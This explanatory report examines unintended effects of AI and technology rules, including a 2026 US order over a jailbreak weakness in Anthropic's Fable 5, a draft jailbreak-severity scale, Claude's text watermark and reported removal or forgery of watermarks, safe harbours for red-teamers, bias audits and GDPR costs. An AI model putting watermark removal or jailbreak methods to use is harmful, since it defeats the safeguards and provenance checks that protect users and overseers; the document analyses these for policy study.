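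Better data come from OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to models from many companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 31 percent of the text on its platform in the first week of December 2025 and 73 percent in the week of 9 November 2026. These figures alone don't show that the June order caused harm, because the growth was spread over a year in which open-weight models became much better at long tasks, and they were also cheaper. Closed models, such as Claude, still received nearly three-quarters of customers' spending.

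These annual figures can't isolate 19 days in June, and nobody seems to have published figures that do. A suitable test would compare, week by week, developers who used Fable 5 before the order with similar developers who had never used it. If the first group moved to Chinese models in June and stayed there after 1 July, the order would be a likely cause.

The effect may be small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few customers can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models also remained available, and switching to one of those was probably easier than switching to another company. A larger effect might come later, if foreign customers decide not to build on American models that the US government can turn off.

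### Did the government expect a worldwide shutdown?

The text of the order covered only foreign nationals, so Anthropic went beyond it by cutting off Americans as well. But Axios reported that officials had spent hours that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model, and a source at the company said they had demanded at 1 p.m. that both versions come down. The letter with the order arrived more than four hours later. Officials who had asked for a complete shutdown that afternoon were probably not surprised to get one that evening.

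The shutdown therefore went further than the text of the order required, but it was probably not an unintended consequence. It may even have been the order's purpose. If so, the officials got the result they wanted even if they didn't know that Anthropic was unable to check nationality, and so hadn't foreseen why it would happen.

The reaction abroad is a better candidate for an unintended consequence, because it worked against another of the administration's aims. In July 2025, President Trump created a programme to promote American AI systems to allies (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). After the shutdown, politicians in France and Britain argued that their countries should not depend on technology that a foreign government can turn off. The order may have strengthened an existing movement. European governments had similar worries before June,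 and the European Commission had proposed measures on technological independence earlier that month.

Nobody has published a forecast of the order's effects that officials wrote before issuing it. Without one, their later statements about what they expected are the kind of recollection Merton warned about.

### More false alarms and a shared scale

Access to Mythos 5 returned in stages, and on 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use it again. The group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Selective access was possible by then because there had been two weeks to arrange it and the list of known customers was short. An order with a later start date, or one that named organisations rather than nationalities, might have avoided part of the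 shutdown.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter to close the weakness Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the filter stops the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Each of these false positives is fairly mild, because the system tells the user about the block and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Before the order, Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users had complained. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how many more false positives the new filter causes.

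A small improvement in safety can cause many false positives when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million programming requests are harmful. One filter catches 95 of these and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the others, or about 5,000. A stricter filter catches 99 and wrongly blocks 1 percent, or about 10,000. The stricter filter stops four more harmful requests but wrongly blocks about 5,000 more harmless ones. This could be worthwhile if one of the four would have shut down a hospital, but not if all four would have produced something that any search engine can find. Regulators and outsiders would need the false-positive rate to judge whether the stricter filter is worthwhile.

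The episode may also have had benefits. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, which is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do.
2. Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
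3. Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the method.

A scale like this would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides were arguing mainly about capability gain and breadth. If governments used it, developers would also know better which weaknesses could lead to an order, so they would have less reason to block harmless requests as a precaution. But it was only a proposal when Anthropic described it. Amazon and Anthropic were also on opposite sides of the dispute it was meant to prevent, so they may disagree about how to score particular cases.

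Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious weaknesses. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since the company had worked with government testers for nearly two years and the president had set up a voluntary testing arrangement ten days before the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary lifted the controls in a letter, on the condition that Anthropic keep cooperating, and kept the power to reimpose them.

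That power can influence companies that have received no order. Sobhan also reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not think the process was optimal. A person familiar with the events told Axios that this amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", although the executive order of 2 June did not make licensing compulsory. Under the formula, a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best model for 19 days will assume a larger penalty and hold back more often in doubtful cases.

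### The European duty to mark AI text

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark the text, images, audio and video their AI systems generate, so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Anthropic decided to mark Claude's text worldwide, including some text that the law exempts. Some reports said this was already happening on 2 August, but in mid-August the company's help page still listed no marked models, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship*. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for all its main models, including old ones such as Opus 3.

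The mark in text is a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers can't see. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024:

1. Claude writes one word at a time. At many points several words would do equally well, such as "grey" or "overcast" for a cold day.
2. Normally a random number decides between them.
3. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words decide instead. The choice still looks random to anyone without the key.
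4. A detector that has the key checks whether the words match the choices that the key would have produced.

The detector works better on long texts because they contain more of these choices. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose that half of the choices in ordinary text match the key by chance, and 70 percent match in watermarked text. If an ordinary text had 200 choices, 140 or more would match less than once in ten million times. If it had only 10, 7 or more would match about 17 percent of the time, so seven matches would be weak evidence of a watermark.

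Much of the public argument mixed up the law's requirements with the company's choices, which differ as follows:

| | What the EU rules ask for | What Anthropic does |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Marks from providers that serve the EU market | Marks worldwide |
| Grammar and spelling corrections | Exempt | Marks the words Claude changes, often too few to detect |
| Translations | Exempt, according to the Commission's guidelines | Marks them in full |
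| Text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) | No watermark needed under the voluntary code of practice | Marks it, though detection is unreliable |
| Computer code | Exempt, according to the guidelines | Marks it only where wording is free, as in comments |

About 190 organisations have signed the code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the marking duty. The duty itself is binding, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

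### Why the company marks more than it must

*An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (Stan, 2026) attributes Anthropic's marking of exempt text to how the watermark works. It operates inside the model, where nothing distinguishes a complete draft from a corrected comma. To leave out exempt text, Anthropic would have to sort requests by purpose, and many requests have more than one, as when someone asks Claude to fix the grammar of a letter and then add a paragraph. Marking everything costs almost nothing, because according to Anthropic the watermark adds no computation that users would pay for. A firm that can avoid a large fine at almost no cost will do so even if the risk of being fined is tiny.

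The decision to mark text worldwide is harder to explain. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Mike Masnick of Techdirt doubts this, since websites often treat visitors differently by country. He has a point about visitors, but an American company may write a brochure in Chicago and publish it in Paris, and the Act can apply to a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU. Some of the marking outside Europe may therefore be legal caution rather than a technical necessity.

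Over-compliance can be beneficial. The worldwide watermark is a side effect of a European law, and readers in Brazil or Canada may benefit from being able to find out that a machine wrote something, though their legislators had no say in it.

### What the critics claim

Critics of the watermark argued that it must make Claude's writing worse because it influences which words the model picks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the reply from Kalina Bontcheva and Dino Pedreschi, two professors who helped lead the drafting of the code of practice. Bontcheva said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code sets a limit of 200 tokens, and Pedreschi agreed. Anthropic also marks texts shorter than that, so the reply supports the code more than it supports Anthropic's practice.

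Anthropic reports that watermarking caused no loss of quality in its own tests. The strongest evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which watermarked some of the answers Gemini gave to real users. Users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers did not differ significantly. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Ratings might miss a slight effect on a poem, but they would very probably have shown a serious decline.

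The risk of false accusations deserves more attention. Masnick expects people to treat the watermark as proof of cheating, although it shows only that Claude was probably involved. Light proofreading is unlikely to leave a detectable watermark, though Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release written by a person could carry one after Claude had merely cleaned it up. If Claude changes ten words in a long text, those ten are usually too few to detect, and the person's own words match the key only by chance.

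The fear is more reasonable for translations. Suppose a teacher finds the watermark in 100 essays. Claude drafted 60 of them, and students wrote the other 40 in their own language and asked Claude to translate them. If Anthropic marked only what the law requires, only the first 60 would have the watermark. Because the company marks everything, a teacher who treats the watermark as proof of cheating wrongly accuses 40 students. The extra marking also makes the watermark less informative, which works against the law's purpose. Anthropic already offers the detector to regulators, journalists, eligible educational organisations and others, and warns that a positive result is not conclusive.

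Anthropic could offer a translation service without the watermark, but people who wanted to hide an AI draft could then run it through that service. Some of them can already hide it in other ways. Search Engine Journal describes experiments in which researchers at ETH Zurich removed or forged other watermarks for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80 percent, but they did not test Claude's. If Claude's watermark is as easy to remove, exempting translations would help few people cheat who couldn't already, and it would protect students who have no reason to hide anything.

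## Rules that discourage people from looking for danger

Some rules give people a reason not to look for dangers. A rule can make safety research slower, more expensive or legally risky, so researchers do less of it. A duty to publish bad results can also leave a company better off not knowing about a problem than discovering it. In both cases, the dangers that nobody finds offset the rule's benefits, and this offset is unusually hard to measure because the dangers remain unknown.

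### A company decides whether to run a test

Suppose a company can test its product for a serious flaw at a cost of $1 million (the figures here are invented). There is a 20 percent chance the flaw exists. If the company finds the flaw, it can make repairs and avoid accidents that would have cost the company $15 million. The test is therefore worth 0.2 × $15 million = $3 million on average, which is more than it costs, so the company runs it.

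Now a law obliges the company to publish the result of any such test. Publishing a bad result leads to lawsuits and lost sales of $12 million, so finding the flaw is worth only $3 million instead of $15 million. The company runs the test if:

chance of a flaw × (value of finding it − cost of publishing it) > cost of the test

The left side is now 0.2 × $3 million = $0.6 million, which is less than the test costs. The company doesn't run it, and a law meant to inform the public about flaws leaves even the company ignorant of this one. Other circumstances change the answer:

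| Circumstances | Average gain from testing | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to publish | $3.0 million | Yes |
| Duty to publish any result | $0.6 million | No |
| The same duty, but publishing a good result brings in $1 million of new business | $1.4 million | Yes |
| The same duty, but a company that skips the test has a 10 percent chance of a $5 million fine | $1.1 million | Yes |

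A legislature could also let the company repair the flaw before publishing. If that reduced the cost of publishing below $10 million, the company would run the test without any fine or reward.

Companies that avoid testing their products can also lose sales. Customers may take a company's silence as a bad sign and buy from someone else, but only if they know that it could have tested its product.

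The company could also run the test, fix the flaw and hide the result. That breaks the law and misleads the public, but the product is safer than if the company had never tested it.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

In 1995 an American with ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria by fax and telephone, and no law prohibited anyone from acquiring them. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how this led to the first US rules on shipping such organisms. In 2001 letters containing anthrax infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held anthrax, but the government knew only of those that had sent or received it since April 1997.

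Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people, such as those convicted of serious crimes, from possessing listed organisms. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register, secure the organisms and submit their staff to background checks. *Sweeping controls on select agents* (Brickley) reported an estimate that the rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year.

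The same laboratories work on vaccines and treatments. The scientists Casadevall and Relman warned that the rules might backfire by hindering this work and so leaving society more vulnerable to both attacks and natural epidemics.

Dias and colleagues looked for such effects in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, left out those that the rules could not have affected, such as review articles, and compared the totals with research funding. Their comparison group was research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not on the government's list. The first two columns of figures below come from Morse, and the last follows from them:

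| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax (controlled) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola (controlled) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not controlled) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the controlled organisms, which cause anthrax and Ebola, had become roughly two to five times as expensive. But research on *Klebsiella*, which the rules didn't cover, became more expensive too. If anthrax and Ebola research had followed the same trend, a million dollars would have paid for about 11 anthrax papers or 9 Ebola papers. The actual cost per paper was 3.7 times as high as under that trend for anthrax and 1.5 times as high for Ebola.

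Even these lower figures may overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for research on anthrax and Ebola rose sharply after the attacks, while funding for *Klebsiella* research probably did not. When money arrives faster than trained staff and suitable laboratories, each dollar probably produces fewer papers regardless of the rules. Morse adds that the study did not consider the kind of research funded or the rising price of laboratory animals, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The researchers acknowledged that they could not match funding to particular papers, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010).

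Interviews make it likely that the rules caused at least some of the increase. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some researchers reported the paperwork doubled the time their work took. She also said that research money was going to guards, walls and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an army laboratory, said that getting into a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by the time of the study. The army also has its own rules, so the two laws didn't cause all of that delay.

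Research on these organisms still grew, with more papers each year, more institutions taking part and new scientists entering the field, although many soon left. The rules probably made each discovery more expensive, but they did not stop the research.

Nobody can say whether the rules backfired, because their benefit is just as uncertain. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but there is no good baseline from before the rules to compare this with. Morse, who co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules in the 1990s, cites a survey in which 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these organisms, so people who complain about the paperwork may still think the rules are worth having.

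### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, puts employers in a position close to that of the company in the invented example. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such software unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor must be independent.

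The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the software selects divided by the share it selects of the most-selected group. If the software selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, but under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it.

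*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calculates that an employer that ignores the law faces fines of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. Breaking the law may therefore be cheaper than complying for an employer that expects a bad result.

To find out what employers did, they asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. Each student had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. The results were:

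| Employers | Number searched | With a published audit | With a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

It would be easy to conclude that 95 percent of employers broke the law, but the figures don't show that. Wright and colleagues list several reasons why someone might find no audit, and they have different legal consequences:

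| Why nobody can find an audit | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such software | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover how it uses the software | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its software |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the software |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
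| It published the audit somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the law requires a clear and conspicuous place |

Outsiders can't tell the six apart. Researchers can count employers that comply, but not those that break the law, because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The second row of this table matters most. The law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example if its score counts for more than any other factor. The law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 34 percent and the interview and the CV 33 percent each. It no longer applies if the employer swaps the weights of the software and the interview, although the software and most of the decisions stay the same. An outsider can't see the weights. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails,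 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published audits may also make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet staff at auditing firms, interviewed for a related study, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several firms had clients that paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. If 60 of 100 employers had good results and all published them, while only 2 of the other 40 published theirs, a reader would see 62 audits and think 97 percent of the tools were fine.

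Wright and colleagues say that their data can't prove this. Employers with fairer software may be more willing to pay for an audit. One employer said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but kept it elsewhere. That might reduce discrimination or increase it, because the people who replace the software can be biased too, and nobody has to audit them.

### How the city enforced the law

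In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

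According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The 17 problems were therefore all found at employers that had at least tried to comply, and the count leaves out employers that had published nothing. The state's auditors, the Office of the New York State Comptroller, report in their newsletter *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025) that the city had trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

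The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and testified that it had not received a significant number of them. This is poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. Complaints may also not have reached the department: 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line never did, and the operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

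The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a way to find breaches that nobody had complained about, so its evidence on compliance may not improve much.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

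This is a chance to learn why so few employers published audits. Researchers could search the same 391 employers again. If many more audits appear and those employers had been using the same software all along, a lot of them were probably breaking the law in 2023. If the number stays low, the reason will still be unclear, because employers could have dropped the software or given it less weight in their decisions. A better law would make every large employer state whether it uses such software and, if it claims an exemption, why, so that publishing nothing would clearly be a violation.

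### Outside researchers who test AI models

People outside an AI company who look for dangers in its models depend on the company for access. Much of this work is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Testers may have to ask a model for help that the company's terms of use prohibit, and the company can close their accounts or sue them for it.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, they would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, they would not close researchers' accounts for such work. Researchers need both, since a promise not to sue is little help if they lose access to the model. The paper also says that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith,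 as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

These obstacles come from company policies rather than safety laws, but a law could make them worse. A developer may have to report every weakness that an outsider finds. It could even lose its product for a while, as in June 2026, when the US order against Anthropic followed a report by Amazon's researchers. This gives developers a reason to admit fewer testers. A law could also reduce the obstacles by protecting testers who act in good faith and report flaws privately first.

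### Have the state laws made safety documents less informative?

The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois largely avoid the main weakness of Local Law 144. They apply to developers whose computation and revenue exceed set thresholds, and a developer can't change either figure by describing its decisions differently. A company clearly above both thresholds is in breach if it publishes no safety framework.

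The content of the framework is a harder problem, since the threat of fines for breaking it may lead a developer to keep it vague. A company that had promised to "test every new model for help with biological weapons and publish the score" would break its promise if it skipped a test that it expected to go badly. If it had promised only to "evaluate relevant risks as appropriate," it could skip the test, because that promise is almost impossible to break.

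To see whether this is happening, researchers would have to compare each company's documents from before and after the law and count the named tests, numerical limits and dates the company commits to. Page counts would be misleading because a longer document can contain fewer specific commitments. It is early for this comparison because only one of the three laws, California's, is already in force.

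The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a partial baseline. Its average for 2025 was low, although IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The other 12 companies averaged about 36. Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies to submit reports on themselves. Seven did, and the researchers wrote the reports on the other six companies they scored.

Companies and researchers prepared these reports in May and June 2025, before California's law took effect and before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August, so those duties probably did not cause that year's fall in the average score. Critics may blame the new laws if the next score is lower still, but the decline began before them. The index also measures how much companies disclose, not how hard they look for danger, so a company could score well by describing a few easy tests in full.

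### When a duty to report leads to more discoveries

Disclosure rules can also reveal dangers. In 2001 the US government couldn't list the laboratories that held anthrax. By the end of 2012 it had registered more than 400 facilities and approved over 13,000 people to work with the controlled organisms. Between 2004 and 2010 laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or accidentally released organisms. Without a duty to report, outsiders would probably never have heard of most of these incidents.

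Local Law 144 has had a similar effect on a small scale. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. Even an employer that keeps a bad audit private has learned something it might otherwise have missed, and can change the software.

Protecting whistleblowers makes it harder for companies to hide bad results. In the invented example at the start of this section, a company that hides a bad result avoids $12 million in lawsuits and lost sales. If the fine for hiding it is $20 million, the company can expect to save money by hiding it unless the chance of being caught is above 60 percent. Outside inspectors would rarely catch 60 percent of hidden results, but the company's engineers know about the test, and they are more likely to speak up if the company can't punish them.

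Whistleblower protection could also backfire, because a company that expects its engineers to report a hidden result may decide not to run the test at all. The protection therefore works best alongside a duty to test, so that employees can report a skipped test as well as a hidden result. If such reports raised the chance of the $5 million fine for skipping the test from 10 to 50 percent, the expected fine would rise from $0.5 million to $2.5 million, more than twice what the test costs.

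## Compliance costs that favour large companies

Tests, audits and paperwork cost money, and much of that cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose that a rule costs every company $1 million a year, and that each would otherwise earn a profit of 10 percent of its revenue:

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit before the rule | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
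| $5 million | 20% | $0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| $50 million | 2% | $5 million | $4 million |
| $500 million | 0.2% | $50 million | $49 million |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | $10 billion | $9.999 billion |

The smallest company now loses money and may have to close. The cost barely affects the largest, which may even gain from the rule. If 200 companies with $5 million each in revenue close and the largest picks up a tenth of their sales, it earns another $10 million in profit, ten times what the rule costs it.

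Some compliance costs grow with a company's size, such as the cost of answering customers' requests to delete their data. But paying a lawyer to interpret a new law costs about the same whether ten people use the product or ten million.

### Regulatory capture

Fixed compliance costs can drive out small companies even if nobody wanted that. Regulatory capture is a different problem, in which firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The standard account is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises Stigler's argument that firms with a lot at stake have stronger reasons to influence a rule than consumers, whose interests are spread thinly.

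For example, suppose weakening a rule would earn each of three companies $100 million and cost each of 100 million customers $5. The customers would lose $500 million and the companies would gain only $300 million. But each company could sensibly spend millions on lobbying, while hardly any customer would write a letter to save $5. Regulators may favour the companies even without being bribed, because they depend on the industry's experts or hope to work for the industry later.

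Fixed compliance costs and regulatory capture need different remedies. Exempting small companies removes the fixed cost for them, but it does little good if the largest companies have written the rest of the rule. An increase in market concentration after a law passes is not in itself evidence of capture. A large company's support for the law isn't either, since the company may want a rule that also binds its competitors.

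### What a privacy law did to websites' suppliers

The best-measured precedent is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018 and restricts how companies collect and use personal data. Its maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of yearly revenue, whichever is larger. The maximum is therefore €20 million for every company with yearly revenue below €500 million, even one with revenue of €5 million.

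Websites use outside suppliers to place advertisements, count visitors and show videos. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers when it opens a page, so software can record which ones a site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used such software on more than 27,000 popular websites, connecting through France so that the sites would treat them as European visitors. They scanned the sites once just before the deadline and 13 times between then and December 2018.

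They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares. If four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest disappears and the others sell as much as before, their shares become about 44, 33 and 22 percent and the index rises to about 3,580. A monopoly scores 10,000. The changes from the level before the GDPR were:

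| Type of supplier | Suppliers per site, after one week | Suppliers per site, end of 2018 | Concentration, after one week | Concentration, end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Visitor statistics | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

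Google and Facebook account for the overall increase in concentration; among all other suppliers, concentration fell by 6 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

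By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, although it persisted in advertising. Websites may have decided that the legal risk was small, since regulators imposed no major fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The number of suppliers per site had also been growing by about 6 percent a year before the GDPR, so some of the recovery was probably growth that would have happened anyway. Johnson and colleagues could not separate these explanations because the GDPR also covers foreign websites that target Europeans, which left them without a comparison group. Their one-week figures are more reliable because little else is likely to have changed in a week.

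The websites dropped small suppliers within days, before compliance costs could have put those suppliers out of business, so fixed costs can't explain the change. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large suppliers because they offered a better product or seemed legally safer. AI rules could have the same effect without costing small suppliers anything directly. For example, a hospital that is liable for the software it uses may choose a famous company over a better but unknown one.

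### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of apps available fell by about a third in 2018, from a peak of 2.8 million. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent after the GDPR took effect.

Losing many of these apps probably did little harm, since the apps that left had together made up only about 3 percent of all usage. Some were probably apps the law was meant to discourage. Within a quarter, 30 percent of apps that asked for sensitive data, such as a user's location or contacts, had left, compared with 16 percent of other apps.

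The apps that were never released may matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. If developers had known in advance which apps would succeed, the higher cost would mainly have prevented failures. Evidently they could not predict success very well, so the higher cost also prevented many apps that people would have used. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the long-run loss is about a third of the value that consumers get from apps, assuming that the GDPR caused the whole drop in new apps.

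In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns argue that Google itself removed many of the apps. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it removed apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten-year history. Many of these were probably outdated or copies of other apps. More than 100,000 apps disappeared in one day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

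This is a strong objection to the figures on apps that left, but a weaker one to those on new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. The decline began before May 2018 in both stores, perhaps because developers anticipated the law or because something else discouraged them.

In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers left Google's store, as did between 38 and 50 percent of apps from developers in each of six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but Google removing apps worldwide would produce the same pattern, so comparing countries can't show which explanation is right. The law probably caused at least some of the losses, though. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they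 had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

### What the AI Act might cost

The total cost of the EU AI Act's strictest duties depends on how many systems count as high-risk and how much compliance costs for each one. The European Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk, according to an opinion piece from the FII Institute (2026). A survey of 113 start-ups by KI Bundesverband, a German industry association, put the share at 33 to 50 percent. If the true share were 40 percent rather than 10, the total cost would be four times as high as expected, even if the estimated cost per system was right.

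The two ranges don't necessarily conflict. The Commission's figure covers all AI systems, including spam filters and other simple tools, which start-ups may be less likely to sell. The association also had an interest in a high figure, and it ran its survey before the law was final.

TechRound's *Experts Comment* puts the cost of showing compliance for a single high-risk system at six figures. Its example is CV-screening software, for which a three-person start-up has the same duties as a company with 10,000 employees. A cost of €100,000 would be 20 percent of revenue for a start-up that earns €500,000, but 0.005 percent for a company that earns €2 billion.

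The Commission also estimated that the simpler rules it proposed for smaller companies in November 2025 would save them at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). That would average €22,500 per company if 10,000 benefited, or €2,250 if 100,000 did. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the wider package of digital reforms overly simplistic and one-sided, because other effects could outweigh the savings. It also warns that looser rules could strengthen large foreign technology companies. Critics thus say that both strict and loose rules favour the largest companies, and nobody has good enough data to say which effect is larger.

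### Lighter duties for smaller companies

The EU adopted simplified AI rules in July 2026. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, they include simpler technical documentation, lighter quality management requirements and a cap on fines for eligible smaller companies. Smaller companies also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision.

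The EU extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which the proposal defined as companies with up to 750 people and €150 million in turnover (Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that growing companies previously lost their support as soon as they became too large to count as small or medium-sized. They now lose it when they outgrow the higher limit, so any incentive to stay small enough to qualify now applies at that limit.

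The underlying duties still apply, including risk management and conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements). ACT, a trade group that had lobbied for changes, welcomes the relief in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) but says gaps remain.

Lighter duties for small companies can reduce safety, because a badly designed CV filter rejects good applicants whatever the size of the company that made it. An alternative is to base duties on how many people use a product, so that a company's compliance costs rise only once the product succeeds. The AI Act does something similar at an earlier stage, exempting most research and testing before a system goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But experience with apps suggests that developers often learn whether people want their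 product only after launch, when this exemption no longer applies. Delaying duties until a product is popular would be reasonable for a hiring tool, but not for a model whose first misuse could kill people.

The American frontier laws barely affect small companies. The heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, and the lighter ones apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Few companies can afford to train a model that large, so these laws are unlikely to drive many small companies out of the market.

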